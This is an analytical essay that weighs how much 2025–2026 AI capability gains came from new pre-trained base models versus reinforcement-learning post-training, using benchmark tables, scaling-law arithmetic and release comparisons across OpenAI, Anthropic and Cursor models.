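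| Benchmark | Total gain | At equal length | From longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 24 | 9 | 15 |
| MATH level 5 | 34 | 6 | 28 |
| Mock AIME | 49 | 4 | 45 |

By this estimate, longer answers account for 63% to 92% of the improvement. They use up to 30 times as many tokens, and whoever runs the model pays for those tokens each time it is used. A developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its customers.

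Ord is right about the cost, but the split doesn't show what longer answers would achieve without the training. The training taught the model to use the extra tokens, which prompting alone did not do for GPT-4o, so most of the gain needs both the training and the longer answers.

Training a new base model with ten times the compute also raises running costs. Under the usual compute-optimal split, the new model is about three times as large and costs about three times as much per token. That is still cheaper per answer than having a reasoning model write ten or more times as many tokens. Reasoning training therefore saves money on training, but for heavy users the higher running costs may cancel the savings.

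### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI's 2025 releases provide a full-scale but imperfect test. GPT-4.5, released in February, came from a very large pre-training run. GPT-5, released in August, outperformed it on many useful tasks, including coding and search. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model, but Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably used less than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before.

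Until 2024, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. With the new reasoning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and it cost far less because the starting amount was much smaller. The pre-training figures of $200 million and $20 million in Epoch AI's comparison, mentioned earlier, are only illustrations of this tenfold saving. In a note to the same article, Epoch AI puts the training cost of GPT-4.5 slightly below that of Grok 4, which was around $500 million.

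According to Epoch AI, OpenAI did not apply the new methods to GPT-4.5 because it lacked time. Reinforcement learning requires the model to make huge numbers of attempts, which is slower and more expensive with a larger model. It also requires good training problems, which take time to collect, and experiments to get each new recipe right. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were ahead in coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model was also cheaper to serve, though Epoch AI is unsure how much this mattered.

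This explanation is plausible, but it is an outsider's reconstruction and covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have cost more to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 shows that GPT-5's better post-training helped more than GPT-4.5's larger base, at least for the tasks people mostly paid for. It doesn't show that larger bases had stopped helping, as is sometimes claimed, because OpenAI released no model with both the larger base and the better post-training.

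### A specialised model against general ones

A company can also take another developer's base model and train it for one job. Composer 2.5 is a coding model from Cursor, which makes a code editor. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 and Composer 2 (released in March 2026) both start from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. The table shows Cursor's own figures, with two newer general models for comparison.

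| Benchmark | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | 73.7% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 61.7% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

Further training on the same base model raised Composer's scores by 6 to 8 points from one version to the next. The Decoder reports that Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor. Composer 2.5 scores about the same as Opus 4.7 on both tests but is far cheaper, at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens.

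On CursorBench, the company's own benchmark, Handy AI's *Model Drop* lists Composer 2.5 at 63.2%, Opus 4.7 at 61.6% in its default setting and 64.8% at maximum effort, and GPT-5.5 at 59.2%. This is the least persuasive of the three results, because a model tends to score higher on a benchmark that guided its training. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) attributes Composer 2's success to a close match between its training and the work it would do, and lists CursorBench and the design of the scaffold as ways of achieving that match.

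The figures also leave out Kimi K2.5 itself, so they don't show how much the company added to Moonshot's model in total. GPT-5.5 led by 13 points on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work, so the tie doesn't extend to all programming.

### How long can this stay cheap?

Reasoning training took little additional compute for the gains it produced in 2024 and 2025 because developers had previously used so little for post-training. Suppose post-training starts at 1% of pre-training compute and grows tenfold every four months, a rate that Epoch AI cites as one estimate. The first tenfold increase raises the model's total compute by only 9%, and the second raises it by 82%. Post-training then uses as much compute as pre-training, so a third tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5.

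From then on, post-training can grow only about as fast as the whole training budget, which for the largest runs had been rising about fivefold a year. Epoch AI therefore wrote in September 2025 that post-training's faster growth could not last much more than a year, and expected OpenAI to return to larger training runs with GPT-6. It also said that the supply of training environments might limit growth. These are the problems, software and automatic checks that a model practises on, and engineers have to build them.

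Little is public about how developers divided their compute in 2026. According to The Decoder, Cursor says that 85% of the compute budget for Composer 2.5 went to additional training and reinforcement learning. If that budget includes Moonshot's original pre-training of the base model, further training took more than five times as much compute as pre-training. If it covers only Cursor's own compute, the figure is much less informative about how the two compare. Either way, Cursor's split is a poor guide to OpenAI's or Google's, because a specialist that gets its base model for free has good reason to put much of its compute into post-training.

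### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Lambert thinks reinforcement learning mostly strengthens abilities the base model already has. One way to check is to give the base model many attempts at a problem. If it succeeds at least once in 256 tries, reinforcement learning is unlikely to have taught the trained model how to solve that problem.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions further trained by reinforcement learning, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt per problem. With tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models caught up and then overtook them. The table shows one of the runs, Qwen2.5-7B trained with GRPO on competition mathematics.

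| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH-500, 1 attempt | MATH-500, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score on Omni-MATH but reduced the share of problems the model could solve at all. On AIME 2024, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, while a trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Training concentrates probability on the methods the model already uses most, which makes rare methods less likely, and some problems can only be solved by a rare method.

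The single-attempt gains are probably somewhat inflated. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no examples in the prompt, and they report that these models often wrote unformatted or nonsensical replies. Part of the 40-point gain on MATH-500 may come from the model learning how to present an answer.

Critics focused on the results for large numbers of attempts. Answers on AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one on 64% of the problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counted an attempt as a success only if its reasoning was also correct. By that measure, a trained 32-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of its base model on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts.

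They also explain why rewarding answers should improve reasoning. Let α be the chance that sound reasoning leads to the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and q the share of attempts with sound reasoning. With large groups, the average advantage of a soundly reasoned attempt is

(1 − q)(α − β) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. This is positive whenever α is greater than β, so sound reasoning becomes more common. But the proof assumes that the group contains both right and wrong answers. It explains how training makes good reasoning more frequent, which Yue and colleagues don't dispute, and gives no reason to expect reasoning that the base model never produces.

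The experiment is also less decisive than it looks. An 8-billion-parameter model judged the reasoning and had to check for completeness, so it may have marked down solutions that were sound but terse. The difference was less apparent on two easier benchmarks, and training brought no improvement on Minerva, which includes many physics problems. Yue and colleagues themselves read the base model's correct answers to the hardest school problems and found sound reasoning for 24 out of 25 problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests.

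ProRL, a 2025 study of prolonged reinforcement learning, suggested another reply, that the training runs were too short and too narrow. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL found new patterns of reasoning after longer training, but also reported that the model lost some of its ability to solve problems when given many attempts. Most public research stops at models with 32 billion parameters, so it cannot rule out that training runs on the scale of o3's have different effects.

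### Later evidence

Further training appears to add some abilities and remove others at the same time. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked individual problems while training a 7-billion-parameter model. Some problems that the base model had failed in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but a larger number became unsolvable. Stopping early would have kept nearly all of the single-attempt gain. Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the training problems, the single-attempt score rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while the score with 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

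Chen and colleagues blame practice on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it will almost certainly solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can only narrow the range of methods it uses. When they trained only on problems the model failed in all eight attempts, its score with 256 attempts rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. GRPO could not do this, because it learns nothing when every attempt in a group fails. Their method presumably can because it gives wrong answers a reward of −1, so even a group of failures steers the model away from what it tried.

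Further training adds more when it includes some reasoning from a stronger model. Cai and colleagues had a teacher write out reasoning for 20 problems at or just beyond the edge of what a model could solve, fine-tuned the model on it, and then applied GRPO. After three rounds of this, the average score with 256 attempts was 9.8 points above the base model's, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. Yue and colleagues also found that a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 beat its base at every number of attempts. Further training can therefore add abilities to an old base model, but in these cases some of them came from a stronger model that had to be trained first.

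*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) sides with Yue and colleagues, but its evidence is weak. The evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems that model solved within 256 attempts rose slightly, from 94.5% to 96.9%, although their view would predict no gain.

How much further training adds may depend on what the base model has already learned. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) distinguishes three situations. A model that sometimes solves the whole problem needs only to do so more often. A model that can do each step but never combines them has to learn the combination. A model that lacks some of the steps probably needs other training first. In Qu's experiments with small models on artificial tasks, reinforcement learning could fail even when a model had mastered every step, because the model never produced a complete solution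 that could be rewarded. A modest number of worked examples that combined the steps fixed this.

That would explain much of the disagreement. Base models are trained on a great deal of mathematics and code, so Yue and colleagues were mostly testing problems of the first kind. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025), a controlled study, found real gains at 128 attempts only where pre-training had covered the task thinly and the practice problems were neither too easy nor too hard. The order of training may also matter. According to *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning only made the model more consistent when it followed fine-tuning on the same questions, but it also raised the score with 32 attempts when applied directly to an unfinished base model. However, 32 attempts is a weak test, because some of the base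 models in Yue and colleagues' study needed hundreds to catch up.

### Agents are a different case

Making each step of a long task more reliable can amount to a new ability. Suppose a task has 20 steps and an agent has a 50% chance of completing each one. It finishes the task about once in a million attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training raises the chance per step to 80%, the agent finishes 1.2% of the time and has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. On a pass@k test, this looks like a new ability, even though the agent could already do every step.

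Zhai, Shao and colleagues looked for such an effect in a 7-billion-parameter model with a search tool in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026). On 100 questions where the second search depends on the result of the first, the original model solved 77 within 64 attempts per question, and the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 81. A version fine-tuned on worked solutions to the same training problems solved 73.

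Zhai and colleagues overstate the first result when they call it a substantial expansion. The trained model became able to solve five questions and unable to solve one, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The evidence for a difference between the two kinds of training is stronger. Nine questions were solvable only after reinforcement learning and one only after fine-tuning, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

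Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, found a clearer advantage on four interactive tasks, where trained agents beat their base models at every number of attempts. To find out why, they put both versions of a 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations and scored the next action. The trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in a programming task and 42.8% in a simple navigation game. When the researchers inserted a mistake just beforehand, those figures rose to 67.3% and 65.7%, respectively. After an inserted mistake, the trained version also completed the programming task 38.5% of the time, compared with 22.9% for the base model.

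Training had mainly taught the agent to recover from errors, and recovery takes extra turns. When Zhu and colleagues allowed only a few turns, most of the advantage disappeared, and on some tasks the base model did better. The benefit of this kind of training therefore depends on the scaffold's turn limit. The training also helps less where a mistake can't be undone, as with a bank transfer or a deleted database.

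## How much has a new base model added?

Developers keep pre-training new base models, even though training an old one further is usually cheaper at first. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much a new base model adds by itself. This contribution is hard to isolate because developers almost never release a new base model without new post-training. Theory predicts part of the gain, and the 2026 releases give some rough evidence about the rest.

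### What theory predicts

A scaling law is a formula that predicts how good a model will be at predicting text, given its size and the amount of text in its training. The usual measure is the loss, which is the average of −ln p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that really came next. Lower is better. The best-known scaling law comes from researchers at DeepMind, who published it in 2022 together with a model called Chinchilla:

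L = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Even a perfect model would have the loss E, because the next word can't always be predicted. The other two terms make up the reducible loss, and one shrinks as N grows and the other as D grows.

Training takes about 6ND operations. With ten times the compute, the best split under this formula is a model about 2.8 times as large that reads about 3.5 times as much text. Both reducible terms then shrink by the same factor:

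2.8^−0.34 ≈ 3.5^−0.28 ≈ 0.70.

Ten times the compute therefore cuts the reducible loss by about 30%. Halving it takes about 90 times the compute.

For Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives a reducible loss of 0.25 and a total loss of 1.94. Ten times the compute would lower the total to 1.86, raising the typical (geometric average) probability of the right next token from about 14.4% to 15.5%. Earlier GPT generations were only two tenfold increases in compute apart, yet users noticed the difference.

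The formula doesn't predict which tasks a better model will be able to do. The loss is an average over every token in the text, and most tokens have little to do with anything difficult. A model can lower its loss by getting better at guessing how football reports continue, which won't help it fix the invoicing program.

Small improvements can also compound over a long task, as they do for agents. Suppose, for illustration, that a new base cuts the error rate on each step by the same 30%, from 10% to 7%. Success on a one-step task rises from 90% to 93%, which a tester might put down to chance, but success on a 20-step task nearly doubles, from 12% to 23%. The formula does not imply that step errors fall in proportion to the loss. If a step depends on a fact the old base never learned, its error rate might fall from 100% to nearly zero.

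The formula also does not cover post-training. o1 and GPT-4o probably share a base model, and therefore a pre-training loss, but their scores on hard science questions differ greatly.

### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5

The ideal experiment would change only the base model. The closest OpenAI example is the sequence from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150.0 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). GPT-5.4 followed seven months later and scored 156.2. GPT-5.5 came out seven weeks after that, on 23 April 2026, and scored 158.6.

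According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5*, only the last of these steps introduced a new base model. The frontier has recently improved by 15 points a year, which would mean a gain of about 2.0 points in seven weeks. The standard model gained 2.4 points in that time, and the more expensive Pro version gained 3.4. If the report is right about the base, OpenAI's first new base model in more than a year put the standard model less than half a point above the recent trend.

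But the 15-point trend already includes gains from all developers' new bases, so a new base may have helped even if the model only matches the trend. OpenAI's own pace on the presumed old base is a better comparison. From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, its models gained 6.2 points in 30 weeks, which was slower than the trend. At that pace, they would have gained only 1.4 points in the seven weeks before GPT-5.5. By this estimate, the new base added about one extra point, or three to four weeks of progress at the frontier. A difference that small could easily come from the choice of benchmarks in the index.

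The comparison also depends on facts that OpenAI does not seem to have confirmed. The Next Web gives no source for its claim. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) calls the model an "incremental but important step" and says that the company trained and serves it on Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems. That training could be pre-training, post-training or both. The paper also says that larger models are often slower to run but that GPT-5.5 matches GPT-5.4's speed per token, which suggests that GPT-5.5 is larger.

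The other evidence is circumstantial. GPT-5.5 costs $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, twice as much as GPT-5.4. In late March the press reported that OpenAI had recently finished pre-training a model codenamed Spud, and Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* uses that codename for GPT-5.5. Together, the price and the reports make it likely that GPT-5.5 has a new and larger base model.

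It is less clear that GPT-5 through GPT-5.4 all share one older base. Some outside observers guess, from prices and each model's apparent hardware needs, that GPT-5.2 moved to a slightly larger base. If they are right, not all of the 6.2 points came from post-training, and OpenAI's pace without a new base was even slower than it looks.

In OpenAI's own tests, the improvement was uneven. The last column gives the change in logits, which makes gains from different starting scores easier to compare.

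| Benchmark | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Change in logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command-line work) | 75.1% | 82.7% | +0.46 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (research-level mathematics) | 27.1% | 35.4% | +0.39 |
| Expert-SWE (long programming tasks, internal) | 68.5% | 73.1% | +0.22 |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 75.0% | 78.7% | +0.21 |
| GDPval (professional work) | 83.0% | 84.9% | +0.14 |
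| SWE-Bench Pro (bug repair) | 57.7% | 58.6% | +0.04 |

GPT-5.5 did better on all six, and also on tests of web research, tool use and hacking. More pre-training should help a little with almost everything, so gains this broad are what one would expect from a better base model. But the large gain in command-line work and the tiny one in bug repair look more like the result of post-training aimed at particular kinds of task. The mathematics result is also weak evidence, since both scores are consistent with a set of only 48 problems, of which GPT-5.5 solved four more.

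The ECI doesn't measure cost, and GPT-5.5 may have improved more on cost than on the ECI. OpenAI reports that it beat GPT-5.4 on all three of its programming tests while using fewer tokens. Early reasoning models, by contrast, gained much of their lead by writing longer answers. But GPT-5.5 costs twice as much per token, so a customer saves money only if it uses less than half as many tokens as GPT-5.4.

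A new base model's first release may also understate how much the base adds. If Spud finished pre-training around March, OpenAI had only weeks to post-train it, but had spent most of a year refining the old recipe. GPT-4.5 was the extreme case, because it had a large base but performed worse than GPT-5 without the newer post-training.

### Mythos Preview against Anthropic's trend

Anthropic's release that month looks very different. On 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it judged too good at hacking for general release. It gave the model only to selected partners, who would use it to secure important software.

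Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model tracks the company's progress on its own version of the ECI. This version uses Epoch AI's method, which estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model on a common scale. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores are not comparable with the public ones. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scores about 152.5 on Anthropic's index and 155.2 on Epoch AI's.

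Anthropic published the most useful comparison when it released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days later. It drew a straight line through the eight models that had set new records up to Opus 4.6, and the line rose by 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the line, about five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7 was 1.0 point above it, which is within the margin of error.

Anthropic also calculated a slope ratio to test whether its progress had sped up. It chose an earlier model as a breakpoint, fitted one line to the trend before it and another to the trend after it, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. The ratio was between 1.86 and about 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes behind these numbers. Progress rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the break at Opus 4.5 (November 2025), and from 15.7 to 67.4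 with the break at Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

These ratios describe a single jump, and they depend on how long a period the breakpoint spreads it over. Suppose progress runs at 15 points a year and one model then lands 6 points above the line. If the breakpoint is two months before that model, the index rises 8.5 points, or 51 a year, for a ratio of 3.4. If it is four and a half months before, the index rises 11.6 points, or 31 a year, for a ratio of 2.1. If it is a full year before, the ratio is 1.4. The 5.8 points are therefore a more meaningful figure than the ratio. A high ratio here mostly reflects how recently the previous model came out, so it is a poor basis for predicting how fast later models will improve.

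Even those are uncertain. Anthropic notes that most of its benchmarks are too easy for Mythos Preview, so few are left to estimate its score precisely, and that a different reasonable selection could make the model look better or worse. The post's author read the scores off Anthropic's graph as roughly 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview. Those readings imply a gain of about 48 points a year, well below 67.4, and the author suspects the error is in the readings rather than the graph.

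The jump is also much smaller when the comparison includes other developers. *How good is Mythos?*, a sceptical analysis from May 2026, estimates where the model would stand on the public index and how far ahead of the trend for all laboratories that would put it.

| Method | Estimated ECI | Months ahead | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only benchmarks that Epoch AI uses | 160.35 | 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
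| SWE-bench Verified replaced, others added | 161.5 | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Conversion of Anthropic's own score | 161 | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

Both results can be true, because Anthropic's best public model had been a little behind the frontier and Mythos Preview moved the company slightly ahead of it. The trend for all laboratories, which changed little, is the better measure of whether the whole field sped up. Anthropic's own trend is better for measuring what a new base model adds, because the company's models presumably share much of their data and methods. The blog post *Opus 4.7 Part 1* also prefers the comparison within the Claude family.

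Release dates add some more uncertainty. Most models enter these charts on the day anyone can use them, but Mythos Preview entered on the day it was announced, which makes it look better. However, Anthropic was using an early version internally from 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Dating the model from then would put it about 7 points above the company's line, but that assumes the early version was as good as the later one, and it was worse at hacking.

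Some of the individual scores are doubtful too. On SWE-bench Verified, Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, ten months ahead of the trend. OpenAI had audited the benchmark and found at least 16.4% of its tasks faulty, mostly because their tests reject correct solutions. A model that solved every sound task and no faulty one would score 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have passed more than half of the faulty ones. *How good is Mythos?* suggests memorisation as the reason. On SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview was three months ahead of the trend. In command-line work and web research, it was level with the best GPT-5.5 version or slightly behind it.

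### One base, two versions

Anthropic made its strongest claims about hacking. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks in an index built like the ECI. Most of the benchmarks test whether a model can develop an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a known weakness in a program. On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that partners received in April was about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval 3 to 13 months). GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (interval 1 to 5 months).

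Some evaluators had tested an earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a copy of the weights saved before training was complete. Its capabilities were very close to GPT-5.5's. A network straight out of pre-training is hardly usable for such tests, so the checkpoint presumably had the same base as the later version. If so, further training raised the model from roughly GPT-5.5's level to one three or four months higher on the index, and the new base cannot account for the whole jump.

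The base model also seems to have mattered. On CyScenarioBench, which requires a model to carry out a simulated attack from start to finish, Mythos Preview scored 29.2%. Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic released seven weeks later, scored 16.6%. Anthropic could have used what it had learned about training models to hack when it trained Opus 4.8. It may have done so and gotten much less out of it, which would fit Lambert's view that larger base models can gain more from post-training. Or it may have held back such training from a model it meant to sell to everyone.

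*How good is Mythos?*, published a month before Epoch AI's index, estimated Mythos Preview's lead in hacking at less than one month and GPT-5.5's as slightly longer. It had to rely on tests that left strong models little room to improve. On one of these, CyberGym, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and GPT-5.5 81.8%. Epoch AI suspects that CyberGym scores can hardly go higher because some task descriptions are too vague. The gap between the models became visible on two newer, harder benchmarks, ExploitBench and ExploitGym. Epoch AI's estimate is therefore better, though its interval is wide.

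Finding weaknesses is a separate skill, and it is hard to separate the new model's contribution from the effect of greater effort. Serious vulnerabilities recorded across 21 large organisations were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised its partners up to $100 million in free use of the model, and earlier models might have found many of the same weaknesses with that much computation. The maintainers of curl, which is very heavily checked software, had already run several AI scanners on their code. Mythos Preview then found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI thinks the model's advantage in this kind of work lies mainly in fewer false alarms and more accurate identification of serious weaknesses.

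### What caused the jump?

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who expects that larger or better pre-training was a substantial cause of the gains in both Mythos and GPT-5.5. Based on Anthropic's total supply of chips, he speculates that the company used around 10^27 operations to train Mythos. The same post cites leaked information that Mythos belongs to a new tier above Opus. Its price per token, four to five times that of GPT-5.5, also suggests a larger model. This evidence is indirect, since the system card gives neither the model's size nor its training compute.

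If Greenblatt's figure of 10^27 operations is right, the run was roughly the size that long-term growth in training compute would imply for the largest models of the time. It would still have been a large step for Anthropic if its previous base models had been below that trend. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, similarly sees Mythos as the product of an ordinary new pre-training cycle.

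Anthropic gives another explanation. It says it can trace the gains it has identified to specific advances by human researchers, which it won't describe because they are commercially sensitive. It interviewed the people involved to check that AI models had not contributed much, and gave some outside reviewers further details. AI's contribution matters under Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of research. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic calculates that this less than doubles the pace of overall progress, because experiments also need compute.

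These two explanations can both be true. A better pre-training recipe is a research advance that reaches users as a new base model. In terms of compute-equivalent gain, a better recipe has the same effect as a bigger cluster. Anthropic's wording could describe an advance in pre-training as well as one in reinforcement learning.

Opus 4.7 helps to choose between those two. The same company released it nine days later, and it scored on the old trend line. A post-training advance that worked on any model should have improved Opus 4.7 too, unless it came too late to be used there. That leaves something specific to Mythos, and *Opus 4.7 Part 1* concludes that Mythos's extra size explains the lead. The difference between the two models, 4.8 points or about four months at Anthropic's usual pace, is perhaps the best available estimate of how much this new base added at release. This estimate is too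 high if Mythos also got more or better post-training than Opus 4.7, as the difference between its early and April versions suggests.

Later Opus models are consistent with this. At 13.6 points a year, the old trend would have reached the level of Mythos Preview around early September 2026. In late May, Anthropic (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did not advance the company's frontier beyond Mythos Preview. So further work on the Opus models was closing the gap gradually at best.

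Other commentators doubt that there was much to explain. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of large language models, and the technology writer Ramez Naam both saw little departure from the trend. Naam used Claude to convert Anthropic's scores to the public index. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that his graph has the wrong score for at least one older model, but the more careful conversions in the table above support his general point. Against the trend across all laboratories, Mythos Preview was one or two months early, hardly more than the usual variation between releases. Marcus and Naam are right about the pace of the field, but their objection doesn't refute the separate finding of a rise within Anthropic's own models.

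For the two models from April 2026, the new base added an estimated one point for GPT-5.5 and nearly five for Mythos Preview. The indices behind these estimates are not identical, but the prices suggest a reason for the gap. GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as the model before it, and about as much as an Opus model. Mythos Preview cost several times as much as GPT-5.5 or an Opus model. A new base is unlikely to add much if it is only somewhat larger than the old one or its recipe is no better.

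### GPT-6 and the end of 2026

OpenAI released its next large step, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September 2026. Epoch AI gives it an ECI of 167, more than 8 points above GPT-5.5, which came out 19 weeks earlier. The trend of 15 points a year predicted a gain of 5.5 points over that period. Measured from GPT-5, OpenAI was about 2 points behind the trend in April and about 1 point ahead of it after Astra.

Astra would be valuable evidence if anyone outside OpenAI knew what its base model was. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, the interviewer asked whether Astra was a newly pre-trained model. Brockman replied that the company was not discussing internal details, but said that Astra was OpenAI's first training run on more than 100,000 GPUs. A run of that size could be pre-training, but reinforcement learning also needs enormous numbers of GPUs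 to generate attempts, and we can't tell from the number of GPUs how long they ran.

If Astra has a new base, its lead of about 3 points over the trend falls between those of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview. If it still uses GPT-5.5's base, further training of that base added 8 points in under five months, far more than OpenAI had gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. The gain from GPT-5.5's new base would then have come late. Epoch AI had predicted a return to larger training runs with GPT-6, which makes a new base somewhat more likely.

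The table sets out what the developers and the press have disclosed about the main releases of 2026.

| Model | Release | What is known about its base |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | April | Size and compute undisclosed, probably new and larger |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April | Undisclosed, on Anthropic's old trend |
| GPT-5.5 | April | New according to The Next Web, unconfirmed by OpenAI |
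| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | One model in two configurations, base undisclosed |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | "Upgrade" of Opus 4.8, base undisclosed |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | OpenAI declined to say |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | November | Undisclosed |

The companies' wording does little to fill these gaps. Anthropic describes Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as two configurations of "a new large language model", with and without certain safeguards. It had used the same phrase for Mythos Preview two months before, so the phrase doesn't establish that there was a new pre-training run. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic calls the model an upgrade to Opus 4.8, despite the new first digit, and says it is not more capable overall than Fable 5. This suggests, but doesn't establish, that Opus 5 is an old base with further training.

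The speed of OpenAI's later releases is more informative. On 22 September, OpenAI announced two cheaper models, which it said it had trained with methods similar to Astra's (*Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*). GPT-6.1 Sol followed on 29 September, with "near-Astra intelligence" at a fifth of Astra's price per token, according to the list of releases in OpenAI's *Research*. GPT-6.1 Terra came on 26 October. A large pre-training run takes months, so at this rate most new versions must come from further training, distillation from a bigger model, or runs that OpenAI had started long before.

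OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, eleven weeks after the first Astra. ПРАЙМ's *OpenAI представила свои последние модели ИИ* (2026) reports OpenAI's figures, in which the new Astra scored 5.2 points more than the old one on a test of multi-step professional tasks. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026) adds that it did so at less than a third of the cost. The new Astra also gained 6.2 points on GDPval v2, a newer edition of the test of professional work, with 22% fewer output tokens. Sol came within half a point of the new Astra on a programming test, at about a fifth of the cost.

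Getting better results from fewer tokens after only eleven weeks suggests further training of an existing base, but doesn't rule out a new one. GPT-5.5 probably had a new base, and it also used fewer tokens than its predecessor and came out only seven weeks after it.

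## Does the model or the scaffold matter more, and is that changing?

Comparing the effects of a better model and a better scaffold requires varying both in the same test. Several studies from 2026 did this and reached opposite conclusions. Much of the disagreement comes from which models and scaffolds they included.

### ARC-AGI-3: new models and a new harness

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of puzzle games without instructions. The player has to work out the controls and the goal by experimenting. People can solve every game. The score measures both success and efficiency, comparing the number of actions a model takes with a human baseline. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, bases its official scores on a semi-private set of games.

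| Model | Official score | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (March 2026) | 0.50% | Official, presumably with the original prompt |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Official, presumably with the original prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.18% | Official, presumably with the original prompt |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% | Official, apparently with a new prompt |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | Official |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 30.16% | Presumably official |
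| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | Official, now called Standard |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 99.9% | Provider Adapter |

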